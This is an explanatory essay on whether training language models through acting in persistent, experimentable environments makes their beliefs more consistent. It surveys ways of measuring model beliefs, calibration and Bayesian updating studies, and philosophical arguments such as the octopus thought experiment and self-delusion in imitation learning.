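# Does training in persistent, experimentable environments make model beliefs more consistent?

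## What a model's beliefs are and how their consistency is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, and it learns much of what that writing describes, such as the names of capital cities and how to fix a bicycle. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began this way. Developers then train many models further by having them act in a game or simulation, or use a computer terminal or search engine, and adjusting them based on the results. Researchers disagree about whether this further training makes what a model treats as true more consistent or more accurate.

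Training in an environment might make a model's beliefs more consistent because acting on contradictory beliefs has consequences that can correct them. For example, someone who believes that a stove is off, and also that the soup on it is heating up, will soon find the soup cold or burn a hand, and will drop one of the beliefs. A model that learns only from text isn't corrected this way. Some documents describe the stove as off and others describe it as on, and the model can predict both well by going along with whichever document it is given. Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has compared a model to a book that praises pizza on page five and pasta on page 17. In a remark quoted in The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, he says it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. But text is often more consistent than this comparison suggests. Most of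 what people write about stoves agrees, because the writers have experience with real stoves.

### Kinds of training

In text pretraining, developers take a fixed body of text and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. This process repeats across trillions of tokens, and the model's predictions don't change the text.

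Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The most common kind is instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to answer questions using requests paired with good answers. The model usually still learns by predicting the next token.

In reinforcement learning, a human rater, a second model or a checking program scores the model's own outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A score that depends only on whether the final answer was correct or the task succeeded is called an outcome reward. Reinforcement learning does not require a world for the model to act in. A model can write one answer to a maths problem, receive a 1 or a 0, and go on to the next problem.

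Environment training updates a model's weights based on what happened when the model acted in a simulation, a game or a tool setting. The model issues a command, the environment returns an observation, and the model issues its next command with that observation in its context. Training then either rewards the model for how the episode turned out or teaches it to predict what follows each action. Predictive training closely resembles pretraining, except that the data the model learns to predict depends on its own actions.

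People tend to use "interaction" for three properties that can occur separately. An environment is persistent if its state carries over from one action to the next, so that a file the model deletes at step three is still missing at step ten. In a stronger sense, the state also carries over from one episode to the next. An environment is experimentable if the model can choose an action to test a hypothesis and see the result. The third property is whether the results change the model's weights.

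A chatbot that searches the web for a customer chooses its own actions and can follow up on what it finds, but its weights don't change. Whatever it learns is held only in its context, the text it is processing at the time. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes learning from examples in the context as adaptation without updates to the model's parameters. When a model is pretrained on the record of a chess game, its weights change and the board persists between moves, but somebody else chose the moves. Reinforcement learning on single maths answers also changes the weights, but nothing persists and the model has nothing to experiment on. So when a model improves after "training in an environment", the improvement could come from persistence, the model's choice of actions, the weight updates or the reward.

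### Reading a belief

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica Hullman (2026) recounts a talk on medical decisions by language models, which an audience member interrupted to object to the word "beliefs". The speaker answered that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether they are consistent. A working definition avoids most of this dispute: a belief is what a model treats as true, inferred from its answers, stated probabilities, internal activations or actions. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder describes a range of agents, from one so disordered that its response to one situation doesn't help predict its response to another, to a perfect reasoner whose every choice follows from a few quantities. On his account, talk of beliefs is useful to the degree that behaviour is coherent enough to predict, so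 a model must be somewhat consistent to have beliefs that can be measured.

The simplest way to read a model's belief is to ask a question and take the answer. A single answer doesn't show how confident the model is, so researchers often ask the same question many times with random sampling and count the answers. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) drew 100 answers to a question and used the share that matched the model's main answer as its confidence. By this measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times is fully confident in it.

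Researchers can also ask a model to state a probability. This is convenient, but the stated probability may have nothing to do with what drives the model's other outputs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning may itself teach a model to state distorted probabilities. Models also sometimes refuse to answer. They often did when Pal and colleagues asked for the probability that a patient had diabetes, probably because of built-in safety training.

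Token probabilities avoid the refusal. The researcher asks for a single letter, T or F, and looks at the probability the model assigned to each. If T has 0.6 and F has 0.2, the measured belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. However, the model must answer without reasoning first, and closed models may not expose these probabilities. Longer phrases are also harder to use, because a rare phrase gets a low probability whether or not it is true. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) relies on token probabilities throughout, but says it is unclear whether they match the beliefs that matter for action.

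A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Because the training uses statements with known truth values, the probe may learn some other feature that goes with truth in those statements, such as being widely believed. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for whether an internal representation should count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. They argue that coherence alone is not enough, because many internal structures will approximately satisfy the rules of probability. A model may also have more than one mechanism for handling the same fact. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude has one mechanism for knowing that bananas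 are yellow and a separate, unconnected one for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

Finally, a model's actions, especially its bets, can be evidence of its beliefs. But actions depend on preferences as well as beliefs, so a model that puts an event at 60% and turns down a favourable bet on it may be risk-averse rather than inconsistent.

All five methods leave open whether the belief they measure belongs to the model or to a single run of text. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was due to which piece of reasoning the model had written. A good part of what looks like a model's belief therefore belongs to one particular run of text, and a different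 run from the same weights would have produced a different probability.

### Consistency, truth and calibration

Belief consistency is agreement among a model's beliefs, and it has several kinds. Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer when only the wording changes. Logical consistency means that answers to related questions fit together. For example, the probabilities of rain and of no rain should add up to 1. Consistency over time means that a belief doesn't change until there is new evidence, and consistency with Bayes' rule means that it then changes by the right amount. A model's actions can also be consistent with the beliefs it states.

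A model's beliefs can be consistent in all of these ways and still be false. For example, a model could name Sydney as the capital of Australia however the question is worded, place the parliament there, and bet accordingly.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60% are right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A lower ECE is better, but a model can get an ECE of zero on a balanced true-or-false quiz by giving every answer 50% confidence, without distinguishing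 true statements from false ones.

ECE also depends as much on how confidence is measured as on the model. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on the same 16 models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the confidence that models stated in words had an average ECE of 0.78, which is very poor. Confidence measured by agreement among repeated answers averaged 0.39. The paper's own method, which puts an irrelevant sentence on the same general topic before the question and measures how much the answers shift, averaged 0.17. Answers that shifted less were more often right, so consistency can be decent evidence of truth, at least when the test is whether an answer stays the same despite a distraction.

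Consistent answers to reworded questions are poor evidence of belief in weak models. In the largest study of rewording, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions in five ways each, then gave the originals and the rewordings to 34 models. On average, about 70–85% of questions got the same answer across all six versions. More consistent models tended to be more accurate among those with more than 15 billion parameters (weights), with a correlation of 0.79, but less accurate among the smaller ones, with a correlation of −0.51. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that small models repeat their answers because they understand little of the question. Some may simply be choosing the same option number every time, since six of the small models have almost identical scores on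 every benchmark, all close to the one in four that this would produce.

Multiple-choice tests also hide some inconsistency, because a model has only four answers to choose from. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer in their own words, with random sampling switched off so that any change had to come from the wording. Human checkers agreed 92–98% of the time that the paraphrases asked the same thing as the originals. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but up to 47% of the paraphrase sets had conflicting results, such as a correct answer under one wording and an incorrect one under another. For one small model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a majority vote over the paraphrases differed from the original result on 23% of the questions, yet accuracy stayed the same because the gains and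 losses cancelled out. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering did better, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the conflicts. GPT-4.1 still had conflicting results on 15% of a set of grade-school maths problems.

A reasoner's beliefs are consistent over time if, when no new evidence is coming, the belief it expects to hold later equals the one it holds now. For example, someone who knows they will be surer tomorrow without learning anything should already be surer today. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Kim and colleagues tested for this property by asking Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to answer the same commonsense question repeatedly within one context. The average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

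They then fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. Calibration mostly improved, but not always. On one set of science questions, ECE rose from 0.13 for a plain question to 0.19 for the tuned model in one configuration, and fell to 0.08 in another. The training used the model's own later answers as targets, with no environment and no answer key. Consistency can evidently rise without any contact with the world, so a rise after environment training would not by itself show that the model learned anything true from the environment.

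### Updating by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far a belief should move when evidence comes in. Suppose a model puts the probability that a patient has diabetes at 0.3. Asked about a high glucose reading, it says that 0.8 of patients with diabetes would show one and 0.2 of patients without. The reading then comes back high. The posterior, meaning the probability after taking the evidence into account, is

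(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

An answer of 0.9 would contradict the model's earlier answers, which can be checked without medical knowledge. Moving from 0.3 to 0.9 would require a reading 21 times as likely with diabetes as without, but the model's earlier estimate was four times. The consistent answer, 0.63, can still be wrong if the 0.3 was wrong.

Imran and colleagues turned this into a score for models that had only been pretrained. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "My favourite author is", and compared the probabilities of two continuations, say William Shakespeare and Jane Austen, before and after a piece of evidence ("I prefer reading social observers"). They also measured how probable the model considered that evidence given each author, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the expected shift. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is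 the correlation between the expected and actual shifts over 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of options.

None of the models had ever acted on anything, yet all of them scored above zero and their scores rose with size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. The correlation between score and the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

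However, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model could score a perfect 1 even if every update were a tenth of the correct size. The updates were too small in every model tested, about 0.3 to 0.5 of the Bayesian amount on the log-odds scale. At 0.4 of that amount, the model in the diabetes example would raise its probability from 0.3 to about 0.43 instead of 0.63. Imran and colleagues suspect that this is related to how improbable their pieces of evidence were as text, but they don't settle the question. The choice of score may also explain a conflict in the literature. An earlier comparison by Fluri and colleagues, which measured the size of the errors, found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to the larger GPT-4.

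### Seven models tested on records, bets and challenges

Pal and colleagues went further than anyone before them in testing several kinds of consistency on the same models. They used seven instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first experiment applies the diabetes example to 767 real patient records. Pal and colleagues randomly split each record's measurements (age, glucose, blood pressure and so on) into two parts. They showed the model one part and read its probability of diabetes from the T and F tokens, then revealed the rest and read the probability again. They also had the model estimate how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and calculated from the model's own estimates what the second probability should have been.

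The distance between the two is measured with a Brier score, the average squared difference. (Used against real outcomes, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one.) Llama did best with 0.06, a typical gap of about 24 percentage points. The others scored between 0.11 and 0.25, and 0.25 corresponds to 50 points. Squaring gives extra weight to the largest differences, which may be why the paper's abstract gives a lower figure, an average difference of up to 30%.

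In the same experiment, every model except GPT-4o predicted the actual diagnosis less accurately after seeing all the measurements than after seeing only some of them. The consistency results call for some caution, because the test relies on token probabilities with no reasoning allowed, and on likelihoods for sets of blood measurements, which are unusual things to estimate. An error in any of these numbers counts as inconsistency. Errors in the likelihoods cannot explain the drop in accuracy, though, because that comparison doesn't use them.

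For the betting test, Pal and colleagues took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They obtained each model's probability for an event, then showed it the market's probability and had it bet up to $100 to maximise a stated goal. A model that gives an event a 60% probability should bet on yes if the market's probability is 45%. No model bet on the side of its own belief more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. When the goal penalised large losses, most models' bets were further from their best bet than betting nothing would have been.

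Pal and colleagues tested whether the models knew how to bet by offering them a fair coin at unfair odds, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly. The bets also showed around 85–90% agreement with one another when the goal changed, so they weren't random, but they followed something other than the recorded probability.

The mismatches may arise because the model forms a new estimate when it bets. The betting prompt tells it to form its own estimate first and lets it reason, whereas the token reading allows no reasoning. Seeing the market price could also change the model's belief, but a sensible reasoner who moves towards the price would bet less, not switch sides. Mismatches also appeared with the probabilities the models stated in words. A new estimate explains these less well, because the models gave those probabilities after their own analysis.

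The third test was whether models defend the answers they are confident in. After each answer the user objected, for example by saying that it was incorrect, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether the model stuck to it. They scored whether the rate of sticking rose with confidence, on a scale from −1 to +1, and did not count giving way as a fault. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 over four sets of questions, GPT-4o 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama's score depended almost entirely on how its confidence was measured. On SimpleQA it was 0.64 when confidence came from repeated answers, but −0.89 when it came from token probabilities, which means that the model tended to stick to its answers less often when it was more confident.

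Would ordinary test scores have warned anyone? For updating, yes. Ranking the seven models by agreement with Bayes' rule gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy or by calibration on the diabetes task, with a rank correlation of 0.96 in both cases. For the other tests the link is weak:

| Kind of consistency | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
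| Updating by Bayes' rule | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Betting in line with belief (four versions) | −0.46 to 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.64 |
| Defending confident answers (two versions) | 0.16 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.55 |

With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach almost 0.8 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the lower rows are compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one. The negative correlation between betting and calibration, which Pal and colleagues call surprising, is weak evidence.

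### Newer models and the question of cause

The gap between belief and action looks smaller in later models. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. If a model's stated probability reflects everything it knows about a patient, its decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. In all 16 pairings of model and task, the decision did add information. Combining it with the stated probability improved predictions of the illness by only 5 or 6% on average for the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama.

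The same models did badly on basic probability, so doing well on one kind of consistency evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on others. The chance of heart disease in a group should equal the average of the chances in its subgroups, weighted by size. On this measure the models fell well short of a statistical baseline, and none was clearly better than the rest.

Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tried to predict a model's remaining answers from a single inferred number meant to represent its degree of belief. For the strongest models, which included versions of GPT-5.6, the inferred belief put two cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time. A single probability that the model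 stated directly provided over 90% of that predictive power. The method predicted weak models' answers poorly.

This doesn't quite overturn the betting result, because Smolin and Wilder fit the link between belief and action from the data. A model that takes a 2-to-1 bet only when its belief is above 50%, even though 33% would be enough, therefore counts as coherent. Pal and colleagues would mark it as inconsistent each time its belief fell between 33% and 50%. The weaker models in the newer study often required a higher probability when a decision was presented as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

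The stronger models differ from the weaker ones in size, data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all at once, so comparing them can't show which stage of training caused or removed an inconsistency. Imran and colleagues came closest to measuring change during training. In a side result, they followed four Pythia models through pretraining and found an upward trend in Bayesian coherence, but it was not statistically significant. Lunardi and colleagues tested Mistral Nemo before and after instruction tuning, but the untuned version was one of the six models that seem to have picked the same option every time, so the comparison mostly shows that tuning taught the model to answer the question. Imran and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B without tuning, and Pal and colleagues tested it with tuning, but their scores can't be converted into each other because the first study measured correlation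 on sentences about things like favourite authors and the second measured squared error on diabetes records.

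## The view that acting and seeing the result corrects beliefs

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the effects of different training stages, so much of the case for environment training rests on argument. The interaction view is that a model's beliefs become consistent and true through acting and observing the results, and that text alone is not enough. This view draws on work by linguists, philosophers, psychologists and reinforcement learning researchers, though few of them were writing about consistency and some would reject parts of it.

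### Words without things

In the best-known argument, from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies well. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

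The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that sort of thing. But it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When a bear then chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has only the expressions. They argue that without "a means of hypothesizing and testing" what the speakers intended, working it out "from the forms alone is hopeless". More messages wouldn't help, because they still wouldn't let the octopus test its guesses. Similarly, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs and outputs,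 would have no way to learn how to run a program.

The Java example also shows that the argument requires little contact with results. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Unit tests are text, so if they are enough, a written record of actions and results can partly substitute for acting.

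The main reply is that meaning doesn't depend on contact with objects. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) gives the example of a postage stamp. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and people would still recognise it as a stamp because of its connection to paying for a letter to be delivered. Text carries many such connections because people used their concepts to write it. Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, and that experience of acting may lead to the richest understanding.

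The missing connection between a text model's concepts and the things they describe may be easy to supply. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a text model needed only a few examples to make it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto those of an image model accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept.

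Another reply is that speakers inherit reference from their community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which disputes this reply, describes an example from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen. Someone who picks up the name "Peano" in conversation, and whose only belief about the mathematician is false, still refers to him when they use the name. If a language model can do the same, its words have meaning, but the example also shows that a speaker can use a name meaningfully while having only false beliefs about the person it refers to. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

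The octopus argument is only loosely related to consistency. Bender and Koller say the octopus can get through small talk because those replies only have to be internally coherent, so they accept that text can be coherent without meaning. They predict failure in new situations, where a good answer depends on how things outside the text behave. When they put the bear problem to GPT-2, a small early model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but they have had a great deal of training besides text prediction, so their success doesn't refute the argument.

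### Whether text prediction aims at truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that even if a model's internal states represent the world, they might not be beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but some other representations can be false without being defective. For example, if you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you can imagine that you are without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake.

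Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states according to how well they help predict text. By that standard, a false but simpler picture of the world would be better than a true one if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only pretraining generally have no beliefs and are "arational", meaning that the rules of rational belief don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a toaster.

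The argument also implies, even without this strict use of the word "belief", that a model that learns internet text well should pick up the many contradictions in it. People should have coherent beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues say, because "We learn from a coherent world: a world without any contradictions." Some of the same researchers tested the prediction about models in a companion study by pretraining a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose incoherence they controlled. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was.

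Aiming at truth would push a model towards consistency as well. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 and no rain a probability of 0.6, which add up to 1.5. Its error, measured by adding the squared distances from the truth (a form of the Brier score), is 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37 if it rains and 0.9² + 0.4² = 0.97 if it doesn't. The consistent probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 have errors of 0.245 and 0.845, so they are more accurate in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that obeys them and is more accurate however things turn out.

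But a model could be given a standard of truth without having to act and see what happens. Hofweber and colleagues say that developers could supply one by having human raters reward truthful answers, connecting the model to a camera, or deliberately choosing true text for pretraining. They add that raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

An environment may also fail to supply the standard. If the reward for a coding task depends only on passing the tests, training favours whatever internal states help the model pass them. If a test contains a mistake, the model will get more reward from a false belief that matches the mistake than from a true one. By Hofweber and colleagues' own reasoning, truth is then only a means to an end, as it is in text prediction.

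Hofweber and colleagues accept, though, that a true picture of the world will probably help a model predict text, and a state can be true even if training didn't select it for truth. Imran and colleagues tested pretrained models that had no training in truthfulness, and the larger ones still updated more coherently. The argument gives a reason to expect some inconsistency after pretraining, but no estimate of how much will remain as models grow.

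### Mistaking a choice for evidence

The most precise argument for the interaction view is about cause and effect. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is plays many times and always opens the right box. A model then learns to predict the record of these games, which shows which box the demonstrator opened and what was in it, but not how the demonstrator knew.

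The model predicts well when it only watches. Before the demonstrator moves, it assigns each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the demonstrator opens box 1, the model correctly predicts the prize with certainty.

Now the model has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it follows the record and picks either box with equal probability. Say it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives

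P(prize in 1 | 1 chosen) = P(1 chosen | prize in 1) × P(prize in 1) / P(1 chosen) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model is now certain that it will get the prize, although it guessed. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The error is in the 1 and the 0, which are the demonstrator's chances of opening box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. The model's own chance of choosing box 1 was 0.5 in both cases. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, meaning an action that the location of the prize did not influence. Statisticians write this with the word "do":

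P(prize in 1 | do(1 chosen)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

More generally, P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ), where θ is the hidden fact and a is the model's action. The belief changes only when the model looks inside the box, not when it chooses one. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They ran the game six times for 20 rounds each. The player treated its past choices as evidence in three runs and as interventions in the other three. When the choices counted as evidence, the player settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds,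 although it was paid only five times. When the choices counted as interventions, the player tried several machines and ended up playing mostly the best one in all three runs.

The deluded player didn't change its mind when it lost, because each time it chose machine 3, it took the choice as evidence that machine 3 was the best. Each choice multiplied the odds of machine 3 over any other machine by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, while a loss only divided them by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. So every losing round on machine 3 doubled those odds.

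In ordinary text, the hidden fact is whatever the writer knew but didn't write down. For example, someone who writes that a shop closes at six has usually seen the sign. A model that guesses "six" and then continues from its own sentence may treat the guess as if it came from someone who had seen the sign. Ortega and colleagues add that if developers later train a model on text it generated, this will only confirm its delusions.

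Their remedy is a kind of training they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what an expert would do and chooses its action from that prediction. The expert, who can see the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training scores the prediction against that answer. The game continues from the model's action. Since the model chose without knowing the hidden fact, its past choices carry no information about that fact, and the model learns not to treat them as evidence. It learns to predict the results of its actions in the ordinary way, because those results do carry information.

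A recording cannot replace the live expert. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model chooses box 2, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Splicing in another recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because that expert may have opened box 2 knowing that the prize was there. In this simple game, the model could also learn from its own attempts without an expert. It would find the prize half the time after choosing box 1 and learn to expect that.

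Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the error arises only when something the model cannot see influences both the choice and the outcome. The model would not make this error if the record included the demonstrator's tip, or if the demonstrator was also guessing. They expect the effect to be negligible in many areas where the observations reveal enough. Writers often explain how they know something, and plenty of text records people guessing wrongly. The simulations use exact probabilities rather than a trained language model, so they don't show how common the problem is in practice.

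The deluded model also applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a false account of where its choice came from. This makes it poorly calibrated, since it is 100% confident of a prize that it finds half the time.

### Finding out what nobody has written down

A model could avoid all these errors and still be limited to what people already think. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning inherits the mistakes of its time. An agent trained to imitate people five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People moved beyond such explanations by forming hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds. An agent that can't do this, they say, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

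Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years from one continuous stream of experience. Rewards would come from measured results. For example, a tutor's reward might depend on its student's exam results instead of an expert's opinion of the lesson. The agent would also predict what its actions will do and correct its predictions when they are wrong. This proposal combines a persistent environment with the freedom to experiment, though the learning it describes can happen within the context as well as through changes to the weights.

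Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a system that learned to write mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more while interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that interaction can take a system beyond its human examples, at least when each attempt can be checked reliably. Silver and Sutton don't report whether AlphaProof's beliefs became more consistent.

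*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) draws a related contrast from developmental psychology between language models and children. It describes language models as cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others already know. Children learn from others too, but they also find out what is true by trying things and watching what happens. Passing on knowledge and finding out what is true place different demands on consistency, because a good transmitter of knowledge should be able to reproduce both sides of a dispute, while someone trying to find out which side is right eventually has to give one up.

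However, finding out what is true doesn't always require acting. Piantadosi and Hill point out that someone could work out how gravity behaves just by measuring the motion of the moon, which nobody can change. When an experiment is necessary, reading about someone else's result is often enough. Most people who accept quantum mechanics have never tested it. The discovery argument is therefore strongest for questions nobody has investigated. But many of the inconsistencies researchers have measured in models are about more familiar matters, such as whether a patient has diabetes or how to bet on a stated probability.

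### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. This theorem might seem to support the interaction view. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action. The term is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and some researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators.

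The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent itself must be competent. For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the agent's choices are then enough to work out an estimate P̂ with

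|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose an action works half the time and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps. The estimated probability that the action works must then be within about 0.11 of the true value. For goals of up to 201 steps, it must be within about 0.05.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals when it can't achieve both. Its action shows which goal is more achievable, and enough of these choices reveal the probability, much as a series of bets can reveal how likely someone thinks an event is. This doesn't work for agents that pursue only immediate results, since Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one may reveal nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original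 result to less general agents and to environments that the agent sees only in part.

The theorem shows that a capable agent contains a world model, but not how the agent acquired it. Richens and colleagues stress that the result holds regardless of how the agent was trained. A model that became this competent by reading would also need a world model, and researchers have found representations of the board in models trained only on game transcripts.

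Richens and colleagues trained an agent on a record of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five actions, so the agent never chose a test of its own. As the record got longer, the agent could handle longer goals, and the world model they recovered from its choices became more accurate. A record like this also couldn't cause the delusion in the two-box game, because hidden knowledge doesn't influence random actions.

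Richens and colleagues also don't claim that the agent uses its world model to plan or knows what the model contains. The theorem is compatible with an agent that acts on the right probability but states a different one when asked. It covers only how actions change the environment, so it gives no reason to expect consistent beliefs about anything else.

### What the view predicts

If the interaction view is right, training a model on the results of its own actions should remove more contradictions than training it on extra text with the same facts. The gain should be largest where acting on conflicting beliefs leads to different results. Training in a coding environment should therefore correct conflicting beliefs about what a function returns, but not about which city is the capital of Australia. The model's statements should also agree better with its actions, although the arguments above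 don't explain why they would if the training rewards only the actions.

Applied to calibration, the two-box game suggests that a model trained on experts' records should become more confident in an answer merely because it has just given it, and that training the model on its own attempts should reduce this effect. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's confidence in an answer before and after it writes the answer, with no reasoning or new information in between. This effect might partly explain the drift that Kim and colleagues found when a model answered the same question repeatedly, but they didn't test for it.

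The arguments lead to different answers on whether a model has to act for itself or can learn just as well from a record of another agent's actions. According to Ortega and colleagues, the record is misleading only if the other agent knew something that the record leaves out. Silver and Sutton's argument suggests that acting should help even when the record leaves out nothing the other agent knew, because a model that chooses its own experiments can test whatever it is unsure about.

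The view also predicts that a model will keep its position when a user merely contradicts it, but change it when given contrary evidence. Suppose a model has run a program that printed 7. It should keep to 7 if a user simply insists on 8, but reconsider if a second run prints 8. A model that had only become more stubborn would keep to 7 in both cases. Pal and colleagues' challenges contained objections without evidence, so they don't show whether a model that keeps its answer would change it in response to evidence.

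## The view that text already contains enough

Much of what people write records what someone did and what happened. For example, a programmer posts on a forum that a program crashes, then reports that one suggested fix failed and another worked. Lab reports, repair guides and comments under recipes contain similar records. On the text view, a model that learns to predict enough of this writing will end up with consistent beliefs without acting, because a consistent account of how things behave is the most efficient way to predict all of it.

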